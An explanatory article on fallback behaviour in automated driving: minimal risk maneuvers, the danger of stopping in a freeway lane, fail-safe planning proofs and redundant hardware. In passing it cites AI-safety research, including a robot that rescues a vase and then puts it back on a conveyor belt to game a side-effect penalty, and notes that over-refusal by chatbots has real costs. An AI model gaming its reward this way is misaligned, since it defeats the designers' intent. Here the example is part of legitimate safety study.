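# No safe null action: minimal risk conditions and fallback behavior in self-driving cars

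## Why a car in traffic cannot simply do nothing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving while engaged, from steering and braking to watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses such a system to carry passengers without a human driver. Every ADS eventually meets a situation in which it cannot or should not continue, because a part breaks, fog comes down, or something happens that its designers did not plan for. It then falls back on a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), which takes the car out of normal operation and ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), in which the car is stopped in a place and manner meant to make a crash less likely.

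If the forward radar fails on a driverless car travelling at 105 km/h in the middle lane of a freeway, the car still has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but its estimates of the distance and speed of the traffic ahead get worse. A speed of 105 km/h is ordinary for Waymo's cars, which generally travel at up to the posted limit, often 65 miles an hour (105 km/h), according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, suspended them in May 2026 and restarted them in Phoenix in July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

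The car is moving at 29 m per second. The ADS could carry on as before, continue more slowly, brake to a stop in its lane, or cross to the shoulder and stop there. Each option changes what the surrounding drivers have to do. Stopping on the shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but it requires a lane change with damaged sensing.

A chatbot that is unsure how to respond has an easier option than a car does, because it can refuse. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes refusal as a "null action" in the constitution it wrote for the model. It notes that refusing is always compatible with Claude's hard constraints, a short list of things the model must never do, because every item on the list forbids an act, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also warns that overcaution has serious downsides and that an unhelpful answer is never automatically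 safe, since a person may go without information they needed or leave legitimate work undone. But these harms come mostly from the lack of help. A refusal normally leaves the person in the same physical situation as before, and they can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere.

A car is mostly required to avoid certain outcomes, such as hitting the vehicle in front or drifting into the next lane, and its momentum alone can cause them. The same problem arises in research on preventing AI systems from causing collateral damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses penalizing a system for changing its environment relative to a baseline, often what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That baseline works for a cleaning robot, but for a system driving on a highway, "doing nothing likely results in a crash". Using the state at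 the start of the task as the baseline does not help either, because a system that takes over from a human driver starts with a car already in motion. One remedy the paper considers is for experts to design a policy known to be safe, which takes time and is not always feasible. A minimal risk maneuver (MRM) is an attempt at such a policy.

### Holding, cutting power and braking

"Do nothing" has at least three readings for a car, and they lead to very different places.

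The most literal way to do nothing is to hold the last command, keeping the steering wheel and accelerator where they were. On a straight, empty road this is harmless for a while. But if the road starts to curve with a radius of 1,000 m, a car going straight at 105 km/h is 1.7 m off its line after two seconds, enough to put part of it in the next lane. If a car 40 m ahead, travelling at the same speed, brakes at 4 m/s², the car behind hits it about 4.5 seconds later at a closing speed of about 64 km/h.

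Continuing to drive can go wrong even when every part of the car is working. Engadget reported that Waymo's pause in May followed several incidents in which its robotaxis drove into freeway sections closed for construction. The company decided on a recall in June. According to the report filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the remedy is software that should keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car is already inside one.

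People make many machines safe by cutting their power, and some theory treats shutdown the same way. Carey and Everitt (2023) proposed a definition of an AI system that properly accepts being switched off. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarizes it, one of the definition's three conditions is that shutting down is never harmful. A car at freeway speed fails that condition. If only the drive motor loses power, the car rolls on. If air drag and rolling friction slow it at a steady 0.3 m/s², it needs 97 seconds and 1.4 km to stop, and somebody or something has to steer for most of that distance. Cutting all electrical power is worse, because the sensors and computers lose power too.

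Designers therefore plan for power loss as a separate emergency. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, gives the example of a car that loses its primary electrical supply and uses backup power to reach a minimal risk condition. It also describes a last resort for failures so severe that the automated driving system can no longer control the car, in which a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

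Braking to a halt is still an action, even though it is probably what most people mean by a car doing nothing and is the closest equivalent to a chatbot's refusal. From 105 km/h (29.2 m/s), a car braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, needs 7.3 seconds and 106 m to stop. Over that distance it needs working brakes and steering and some information about what lies ahead, and it ends up stationary on a freeway.

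### Slowing down, standing still and moving off

Stopping a car in traffic puts people at risk while it slows down, while it is stationary, and when it moves off or someone comes to recover it.

The driver behind a stopping car faces different constraints while that car is slowing and after it has stopped. Assume that the follower starts at the same speed as the car ahead and can brake at 6 m/s². The relevant distance is the gap between the two cars when the braking begins or, once the car ahead is stationary, its distance from the follower when the follower first recognizes that it has stopped.

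| Speed | Car ahead | Follower reacts after | Distance the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 km/h | brakes at 4 m/s² | 1.5 s | about 14 m |
| 105 km/h | brakes at 4 m/s² | 3 s | about 52 m |
| 105 km/h | brakes at 8 m/s² | 1.5 s | about 61 m |
| 105 km/h | already stationary | 1.5 s | about 115 m |
| 105 km/h | already stationary | 3 s | about 158 m |
| 50 km/h | already stationary | 1.5 s | about 37 m |

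An attentive driver can easily cope with a car ahead that slows at 4 m/s², because both cars lose speed together. If the car ahead brakes twice as hard, the gap the follower needs grows from 14 m to 61 m, or roughly two seconds of driving. An abrupt stop is therefore a poor default, even when the road ahead is uncertain, unless the car would otherwise hit something.

A stopped car leaves the driver behind less room to brake than a moving one would. At 105 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard covers 44 m before touching the brake and another 71 m while braking, 115 m in all. At 50 km/h the two distances are 21 m and 16 m. Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed and braking distance with its square, so a stop that is a nuisance on a city street can be deadly on a freeway. If a truck blocks the driver's view and changes lanes late, so that the stopped car comes into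 sight only 80 m ahead, a driver going 105 km/h hits it at about 73 km/h.

In *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of publicly documented incidents, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) identify two assumptions behind the MRC: that less motion means less risk, and that the surroundings will adapt to a slow or stationary car. The table suggests where the first assumption fails. The danger in a rear-end crash comes from the difference in speed between the two vehicles. That difference was close to zero before our car braked, and stopping in a moving lane raised it to 105 km/h.

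The risk also grows the longer the car stands in the lane. The car slows for seven seconds, then stays stopped until somebody or something ends the stop. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 20 drivers a minute have to notice the car and deal with it, or 200 in ten minutes, so even a tiny risk for each driver adds up. A stopped car can also cause harm without a crash. Tandon and colleagues list a case in which several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin, Texas, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

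When a stopped car moves off again, it is at first much slower than the traffic around it. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², it needs almost 15 seconds and 213 m to reach 105 km/h. A vehicle coming up behind at a constant 105 km/h covers 425 m in the same time, so the stopped car needs a clear gap of at least 213 m behind it to avoid making anyone slow down. The fault that stopped it may also be only partly fixed. Sometimes a person elsewhere can help, either by giving information or advice while the ADS keeps control (remote assistance) or by steering and braking the car themselves (remote driving). Kröger and Brettin (2026) note in *Automated vehicles* that the connection can drop midway and leave the car in a worse place. If the car cannot move at all, a recovery crew has to come out to it, which puts people on the road as well.

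### Who handles the fallback, and what sets it off

The level of automation determines whether the car or a person has to handle all this. SAE International's scale runs from 0 to 5, and the most important distinction here is between Levels 3 and 4. Systems at both levels drive without supervision inside an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the developer built the system for. They differ in the fallback, the response when a fault occurs or the car leaves its ODD.

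At Level 3, a person in the vehicle or at a remote location must be ready to take over. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 system loses a radar, alerts the person to take over, and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. The person then drives on or, if necessary, brings the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC). Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach an MRC whenever one is necessary, without human intervention. A driverless robotaxi has to meet the Level 4 standard because it may be empty or carry only passengers in the back.

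An internal fault is the simplest trigger. In one of SAE International's examples, a computing module fails in a Level 4 car, and a redundant module takes over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

Leaving the ODD is less clear-cut. A highway system that requires visible lane lines can handle a short stretch of worn paint by using a digital map or following the vehicle in front, and SAE International does not count such a brief lapse as an exit. If the lines stay hidden for longer, the system has to start the fallback, so someone must set the time limit in advance.

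Self-driving cars also encounter events that no designer anticipated. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that when a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in California one August 30, a Waymo car tried to drive on the shoulder, apparently to get around the traffic. Other drivers were using the shoulder to get back to the nearest exit, and the car had to reverse out of their way. A highway patrol officer finally drove it off the freeway.

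SAE International's definition of fallback mentions only system failures and ODD exits. Kröger and Brettin added a class for the unexpected when they compiled their list of nearly 30 reasons for an MRM. They argue that careless behavior by passengers is neither a failure nor an ODD limit, and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated some events. Seventeen entries cover problems inside the ODD, from software errors and lost radio links to flash ice and objects on the road. Four entries concern the ODD's limits and six the unexpected, including hazards that designers considered but that turn out larger than they assumed. The San Francisco power outage of December 2025 fits that last description, since Waymo wrote in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its strategy had worked in smaller outages.

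The classes overlap, and Kröger and Brettin do not claim that the list is complete. For instance, local heavy rain is listed as trouble inside the ODD, but for a system approved only for fair weather it would count as leaving the ODD. Sorting triggers is useful mainly because the cause limits what the car can still do. Unlike a car that has lost its steering, one that has reached the edge of its ODD may have every sensor and actuator intact and plenty of time to find a parking place.

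The right way to stop therefore depends on the situation. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, contrasts a highway car with a minor sensor fault and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar. The car might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while the shuttle might halt at once where it is. Both would then be in an MRC, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International does not define the maneuver used to reach an MRC, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a legal definition that describes it as "aimed at minimizing risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition".

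"Safe" in that definition is a stronger claim than "minimal risk." In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as an MRC. Currently, a car can reach an MRC without reaching a safe state. This would happen to our car with the failed radar if the least risky stop available were in the middle lane and the risk there were above the accepted threshold.

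## Theory: when a stop is safe and when it is not

If even the least risky stop available can be too risky, "safe" cannot be defined as "stopped". Robotics researchers started with the opposite of safety, describing the states in which it is already too late to avoid a crash.

### Inevitable collision states

Fraichard and Asama worked out the idea in *Inevitable collision states* in the early 2000s. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle no matter what trajectory it follows. A state includes speed and heading as well as position, and the definition also accounts for how the obstacles move. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h toward a large wall two meters away. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but neither steering nor braking can prevent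 the collision.

At low speeds this doomed region is hardly bigger than the obstacle, but it grows quickly with speed. Suppose a truck blocks the whole road and a car can brake at 8 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the car can't avoid hitting the truck once it is within half a meter at 10 km/h, 12 m at 50 km/h or 53 m at 105 km/h.

A five-second plan can be free of collisions and still end with the car travelling at 105 km/h, 20 m short of the truck. A car must never enter a state from which no safe plan remains, so the planner has to check the state in which each plan ends as well as the path it takes.

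To show that a car is not in an inevitable collision state, it is enough to find one trajectory that stays clear of obstacles forever. Stopping makes this easy to check when the obstacles are fixed, because a car that brakes to a halt without hitting anything will stay clear of them. Stopping may not be enough when obstacles move. If a truck is 40 m behind a stationary car and closing at 105 km/h, the car is in an inevitable collision state, since the two collide even if the truck brakes at 6 m/s² while the car accelerates away at 2 m/s².

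Applying the definition to traffic requires knowing what the truck will do. *Inevitable Collision States* (2010), a later paper that recasts the concept in terms of probability, points out that obstacles' future paths are generally unknown and that a robot has only estimates. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observed that a robot that allows for everything others might do has to stop and wait too often in a crowd, because so many states could make a collision inevitable. They proposed accepting a certain probability of collision instead.

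*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* weakens the guarantee in a different way. A robot that sees only part of its surroundings cannot be guaranteed to avoid every collision, so the paper uses "passive motion safety", which guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This is a sensible goal for a slow robot in a corridor, where a person who walks into it will probably be unhurt. On a freeway, a car stopped in the middle lane meets the same guarantee even if another vehicle hits it at 105 km/h, and that vehicle's speed is enough to make the crash severe.

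*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) applies the concept to public roads and concludes that even perfect sensing could not guarantee safety there. Other vehicles are too close, their speeds differ too much, and a fast-moving car has too little room to maneuver.

### Accepting a plan only with its way out

In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Magdici and Althoff designed a planner that applies the rule. It optimizes the car's trajectory for what other drivers will most probably do, while always keeping an emergency maneuver available that would stop the car without a collision.

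Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021), developed this into a checking layer that can sit on top of any planner. It repeats the following steps several times a second:

1. The ordinary planner proposes an intended motion, which is comfortable and free of collisions as long as other road users do what is most likely.
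2. A prediction tool works out every place that each of those road users could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. The checker looks for the last moment on the intended motion at which the car could still escape to a state that stays safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff call this moment the time-to-react.
4. From that moment on, the checker plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the places found in step 2. It brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into an adjacent lane.
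5. If the checker finds such a trajectory, the car may follow the intended motion up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to the end. If it finds none, it rejects the proposal, and the car continues on the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe ending.

We can prove by induction that the car always has a safe plan to follow. At the start, the car is standing still and can remain so. In every later cycle, it is already following a plan that the checker has verified to the end. If a new plan passes the check, it replaces the old one; otherwise, the car continues with the old one. The software that searches for trajectories sometimes fails, but the car's safety never depends on the next computation succeeding.

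Step 3 needs a way to recognize states that stay safe indefinitely, which Pek and Althoff call invariably safe. Computing all of them would take too long, so the checker uses a smaller set that it can compute quickly. A state belongs to this set if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead either to brake in time, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop, or to swerve into the next lane. Some states outside the set are also safe, but the checker treats them as unsafe.

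Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. It drove the car toward a foam dummy vehicle at about 10 m/s, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder.

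To see how often the checker would interfere in ordinary traffic, they also recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route near Munich and ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the intended motion. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered a fail-safe trajectory. About half of these interventions were justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Because the car can return to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes, a false alarm need not end in a full stop. Four drives on one afternoon are a small sample, though, and none was on a freeway.

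### Where the proofs treat standstill as safe

In a third experiment, a foam pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The car swerved into the lane on its left, passed the pedestrian and braked to a standstill. By the proof's standard, this was a complete success, even though the car had stopped in a traffic lane.

*Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) derives safe states from at least one state known to be safe forever. Pek and Althoff chose standing still behind a vehicle that has itself stopped, within a permitted stretch of the lane. They prove this state is safe by showing that the car is not touching anything and can keep it that way by holding its speed at zero. They then work backwards in short intervals. A state is safe if the car can reach the standstill from it without a collision, an earlier state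 is safe if the car can reach that one, and so on. Every safe state in this chain therefore depends on the safety of the standstill.

But a stopped car avoids a collision only if nobody else drives into it. Pek and Althoff rely on traffic rules for this. When the car changes lanes, the 2021 planner applies a limit that keeps it clear of vehicles behind it. The planner omits that limit for the lane the car is already in, because the law obliges following drivers to keep a safe distance. If one of them crashes into a line of stopped traffic, Pek and Althoff hold that driver accountable. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this standard "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys traffic rules.

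The assumption is reasonable for a queue at a red light, the situation Pek and Althoff started from, because drivers expect to find one there. Their other example of a safe state, "standstill in dedicated areas", is also uncontroversial. But the distance check would also accept a lone car stopped in the middle lane of a freeway, because a car with an empty road ahead keeps a safe distance at any speed, including zero.

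A stop can be legally safe without being physically safe. The proof covers only who broke a rule, and it does not reduce the speed of the crash when a driver comes upon the stopped car too late to brake.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, based its own model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on responsibility. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin with a car boxed in by others on a multi-lane road. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. The boxed-in car has no such action, because it cannot stop its neighbors from steering into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

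Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a pair. One half is a condition that the car can check immediately, such as a minimum gap, and the other is a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition still holds. For a car following another in a single lane, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if that expression is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at a rate a, and then brakes at a comfortable rate b. The car ahead may brake as hard as B. The first three terms give the distance that the car behind covers before it halts, and the last gives the distance that the car ahead covers.

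Two cars at 105 km/h need a gap of about 66 m with example values that Hasuo cites (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²). When the gap becomes too small, the car behind brakes until it has restored the distance or stopped, according to Mobileye's *RSS explained the five rules for autonomous vehicle safety*.

The safety proof for this rule follows the car only until it halts or hits the vehicle in front, so it doesn't cover what happens to the stationary car afterwards. Hasuo lists five principles of responsibility behind RSS: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. None of them requires a car to avoid standing in a lane. The driver who arrives from behind is responsible for avoiding a collision. If that driver is travelling at 105 km/h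 and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the same formula requires a gap of 175 m to a stationary car.

Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their method accounts for every legal maneuver other road users could make, and its prediction tool can adjust to some individual misbehavior, so it requires less of other drivers. Under both approaches, however, the vehicle behind is responsible for a rear-end collision, including one with a stopped car.

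Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to produce agile driving, because an overly defensive car would confuse human drivers and block traffic. They list agility as a condition for the model to be useful and for the business to grow, but their guarantee against causing accidents does not include it.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Recent planners use the same structure, and most still end it with braking. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) presents a planner that decides whether to overtake and computes the path in a single step. Every plan must end in a region from which maximum braking brings the car to a "Safe Stop" without a collision. The paper treats this stop as an invariant state, meaning one the car can remain in indefinitely. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise assumes that the car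 can stay safe at the end of its plan under a fallback such as controlled braking. It explicitly assumes that human drivers will not do anything excessively irrational or deliberately hostile beyond the planning horizon.

*SanDRA* (2025) is an exception. It uses a large language model to choose driving decisions and computes fail-safe plans in parallel, so that the car can always reach an invariably safe state. On a highway, for example, the car can hand control to an adaptive cruise controller that has been proven correct and follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The car is then safe while still moving with the traffic. For a car without faults on a freeway, this is better than stopping because it creates no large speed difference, but it requires working sensors for as long as the car keeps driving.

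*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, gives a mathematical formulation in which a valid fail-safe trajectory must end in a set of minimal risk condition (MRC) states and stay within a set of safe states until it gets there. Both sets depend on the vehicle's mode. The review also notes that the fail-safe maneuver might itself cause a collision when other road users do not follow the rules.

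### What a failed sensor does to a proof

A proof about a car in traffic holds only if its assumptions do, and a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) often begins because one of them has failed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit RSS to nominal safety, their term for whether a car makes sound decisions when its hardware and software work without error. Pek and Althoff's 2018 paper assumes redundant hardware to leave faults aside, and their 2021 planner assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. The car with the failed forward radar may violate all of these assumptions when it needs a fallback.

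The 2021 method can allow for some uncertainty by enlarging the area that each obstacle might occupy. The drawback is that uncertainty can trigger interventions even when the sensors are working properly. In the Munich recordings, great uncertainty about the surroundings accounted for 38.3% of the justified interventions.

With a damaged sensor, the enlarged areas would also affect where the car stops. To verify a move to the shoulder, the checker has to show that the car will stay clear of vehicles approaching from behind in every lane it enters, but it can ignore the vehicles behind when verifying a stop in the present lane. As the car's estimates get worse, the lane change is therefore likely to fail the check while the in-lane stop still passes. On a freeway, the checker may then choose the more dangerous stop, because the model leaves it to the drivers behind to avoid hitting the car.

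*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an earlier study, by several of the same researchers, that accounted for the following driver. They simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard it braked and how quickly the follower reacted, and concluded that under their assumptions straight-line braking could be considered unsafe. The article also argues that a vehicle that stops without analyzing its surroundings is not performing an MRM, even if it ends in an MRC.

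### When an MRC is acceptable

Engineers who cannot prove that a stop is safe can still ask whether its risk is acceptable. Stolte and colleagues, whose taxonomy of fault responses the teleoperation article adopts, define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". They define an MRC only as the condition a vehicle reaches because its safety mechanism responded to a particular event, so an MRC need not be a safe state. They call a system fail-safe only if it maintains a safe state after a fault, and fail-unsafe if it cannot. A car that performs its MRM exactly as designed but stops in a dangerous lane is therefore fail-unsafe.

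Where the threshold lies is partly a social decision, but what it applies to also matters. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar et al., 2021) argues that judging an MRC requires looking at more than the stopped car. In Kröger and Brettin's summary of the argument, an MRC can be acceptable once one accounts for how often the vehicle carries out MRMs, how risky its position is, and how quickly the stop is resolved. There should also be a hierarchy of fallbacks, ordered by how restrictive the resulting MRC is.

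Some invented numbers show why all three matter. Suppose a car stopped in a certain lane has a 0.0002 chance of being in a crash each minute, and each stop lasts ten minutes, so the chance of a crash is 0.002 per stop. If the car stops like this once in 1,000 hours of driving, the stops add two crashes per million hours. If it stops once every ten hours, they add 200, although each stop is as dangerous as before. If each of those more frequent stops lasts one minute instead of ten, they add 20. An operator can therefore make stopping acceptable by having fewer faults, choosing better places or ending stops sooner, but a developer who promises to do one of these has to show that it happens in practice.

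### A break-even example

The same arithmetic applies to the car with the failed radar, which can stop in its lane or try to reach the shoulder. These numbers are also invented. Moving to the shoulder with damaged sensors carries a one-off 0.001 chance of a crash. Once the car has stopped, the chance of a crash is 0.0002 per minute in the lane and 0.00002 per minute on the shoulder. We assume for now that all crashes are equally severe.

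If the stop lasts T minutes, the risk is 0.0002T for staying in the lane and 0.001 + 0.00002T for moving. The two are equal when T = 0.001/0.00018, or about 5.6 minutes, and moving is better if the stop will last longer.

| Length of stop | Crash chance in the lane | Crash chance if the car moves to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 5.6 minutes | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 10 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0012 |
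| 30 minutes | 0.0060 | 0.0016 |

The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. If the sensors are so badly damaged that the lane change carries a 0.005 chance of a crash, it rises to 28 minutes. If stopping in the lane is ten times as dangerous, for example because the car is just beyond a bend, it falls to 30 seconds. Severity also matters, because a sideswipe during a lane change is usually milder than a truck hitting a stationary car at full speed. If crashes into the stopped car are three times as harmful as crashes during the move, the break-even point falls to less than two minutes. Advice for a real road would require measured crash rates.

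A car seldom knows how long it will be stuck. Suppose that 90% of stops end after one minute, because a computer restarts or a remote assistant answers a question, and the other 10% last an hour. A typical stop is far shorter than the break-even time, but the average is 6.9 minutes, so moving at once still has a lower chance of a crash (0.0011) than staying in the lane until the end (0.0014). Waiting one minute in the lane and moving only if the problem persists is safer still, with a crash chance of about 0.0004 if moving from a standstill is no riskier than moving while rolling. It probably is riskier, since the car has to merge from rest into fast traffic, but in this example waiting remains the best choice until moving from a standstill is about eight times as dangerous.

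Unlike the proofs, the calculation counts a crash regardless of who was to blame, whether the car stops in the lane or on the shoulder.

### The "do nothing" baseline

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar difficulty in measuring the harmful side effects of AI systems. The paper considers penalizing a robot for the difference between the future it brings about and the future that would follow if it acted passively, for example by standing in place. It warns that the passive alternative is hard to define, because suddenly ceasing to act can be far from passive, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box. It suggests starting instead from a policy known to be safe, even if it is not the best one, and improving on it. The paper compares this to reachability analysis, the family of methods that Pek and Althoff use to predict traffic.

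*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines a case that is more like a moving car. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end unless a robot takes it off. If the robot is penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted, the intact vase counts as a difference. The robot then has an incentive to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. The paper proposes comparing each action instead with doing nothing from the robot's situation at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the robot no longer has an incentive to put it back.

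Resetting the comparison to the car's present situation does not help at 105 km/h, because doing nothing from there is dangerous too. If the car would otherwise run off the road at the next bend, a reckless lane change can look harmless by comparison. In 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* considered an expert-designed safe policy, which resembles the earlier suggestion by Amodei and colleagues.

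A fail-safe trajectory is close to such a policy. The car recomputes it several times a second to fit the surrounding traffic, and one could measure the side effects of any other action against it. But the choice of baseline would then determine which harms count. If the fail-safe trajectory ends in the middle lane, stopping there would incur no penalty, even if it harmed the drivers behind.

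## Engineering analysis: driving and stopping with broken parts

A fail-safe trajectory helps only if the car can still follow it. The planners in the previous section mostly rely on redundant hardware to handle faults, so engineers have to design that hardware and decide what the car should do when part of it breaks.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have several terms for how a system behaves with a fault, but they do not always mean the same things by them. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some authors call a system fail-operational if it keeps a core function going until it reaches a safe stop, while others expect it to carry on as normal. Their own definitions apply to a system with a particular fault or combination of faults. Apart from fail-unsafe systems, which cannot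 stay in a safe state, they distinguish three kinds:

- Fail-operational: the system still does its job at least as well as its designers expect of a fault-free one, and it stays in a safe state.
- Fail-degraded: it still does its job and stays in a safe state, but it performs below that standard.
- Fail-safe: it stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state.

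A robotaxi is fail-degraded if, for instance, a broken sensor rules out some trips or forces it to drive more slowly. It is fail-safe if it must give up the trip but can still stop at an acceptable risk.

A part can be fail-safe even if the car around it is not. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system in which two electric motors turn the wheels under purely electronic control. If motor A develops a fault, it switches to zero torque and is therefore fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the specified torque, the steering system as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B supplies less than that, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. In a car with only one steering motor, the same shutdown would leave the car unable to steer.

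Schmid (2021) concludes that highly automated cars need redundant control systems, because a control system that goes silent does not put the car in a safe state. A car that is fail-safe as a whole therefore needs some fail-operational parts.

### What it takes to reach the shoulder

The car that lost its forward radar at 105 km/h is in the middle lane. If each lane change takes five seconds, it reaches the shoulder after ten seconds and 292 m. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 7.3 seconds and 106 m, so the car has to keep working for about 17 seconds and 400 m. An in-lane stop takes less than half as long.

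The steering has to work until the car stops, and the brakes have to work at the end. Both need electric power, as do the sensors and computers. The hazard lights and radio need it for as long as the car stays stopped. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) describes a system that calculates a suitable brake pressure in advance, holds it in reserve and applies it if the electrical system fails, which can slow the car but cannot steer it to the shoulder.

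A car whose sensors have just failed still has a record of where it last detected other road users. One design that Ackermann reviews makes virtual copies of them and assumes that they will behave in the worst possible way. But the record goes out of date quickly. If a vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², after three seconds it is 36 m short of where it would have been at constant speed, and a car without working sensors cannot tell whether that vehicle braked. The car therefore has to stop soon, wherever it is. Ackermann raises this problem with Magdici and Althoff's emergency maneuvers, because driving farther to a better stopping place becomes riskier without fresh data about the surroundings.

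### Losing the main computer

Ackermann proposes giving the car a second, independent set of sensors used only for stopping. He helped develop this backup, called Safe Halt, for UNICARagil, a publicly funded German project that built driverless prototypes for city streets, including a taxi and a minibus. Safe Halt is a research design rather than a commercial product, but his account is detailed enough to trace what happens if the computer responsible for perception and planning fails while the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

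The response relies on a path the computer planned before it failed. Along with the normal trajectory, the planner continually prepares an emergency path from the car's current position to a minimal risk condition (MRC), with a maximum speed for each point. Safe Halt stores the latest version.

A separate monitoring function tracks what the ADS can still do. If it takes 0.2 seconds to detect that the computer has stopped sending valid data, a car moving at 14 m/s travels 2.8 m in that time. The function must not run on the computer it monitors, or it will fail when that computer does. A computer that keeps sending plausible but wrong trajectories is much harder to detect than one that stops completely.

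Once the monitor detects the failure, the car's software disconnects automated driving and connects Safe Halt to the steering and brakes. The main planner has already picked the destination and the path, and Safe Halt follows that path exactly. It may drive more slowly than the stored speeds but never faster, and it uses its own sensors only to look for obstacles on the path.

Suppose the path ends in a loading bay 60 m ahead, and a van pulls into the bay. Safe Halt can stop behind the van, since braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 24 m. But it cannot plan a route to another bay, so the car may stop partly or wholly in the traffic lane.

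This division of labor keeps the backup simple. It also lets the car drive on to a better stopping place after the main perception system has failed completely, which would not be safe with a stored trajectory alone. But Safe Halt does not check that the path is drivable, so if the main planner made mistakes before the monitor detected them, those mistakes carry over to the backup.

Once the car has stopped, it must warn other drivers and call for help. German law, which Ackermann quotes, includes switching on the hazard lights in its definition of an MRC. The EU rules he quotes also require the car to alert its operator, if it has one, and to stay put until self-checks or a human confirm the cause of the stop is gone. The lights and the radio must therefore work without the main computer. Remote assistance cannot get the car moving again, because it relies on a working ADS. Remote driving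 might, if its cameras and controls do not depend on the failed computer. Otherwise a recovery crew has to fetch the car.

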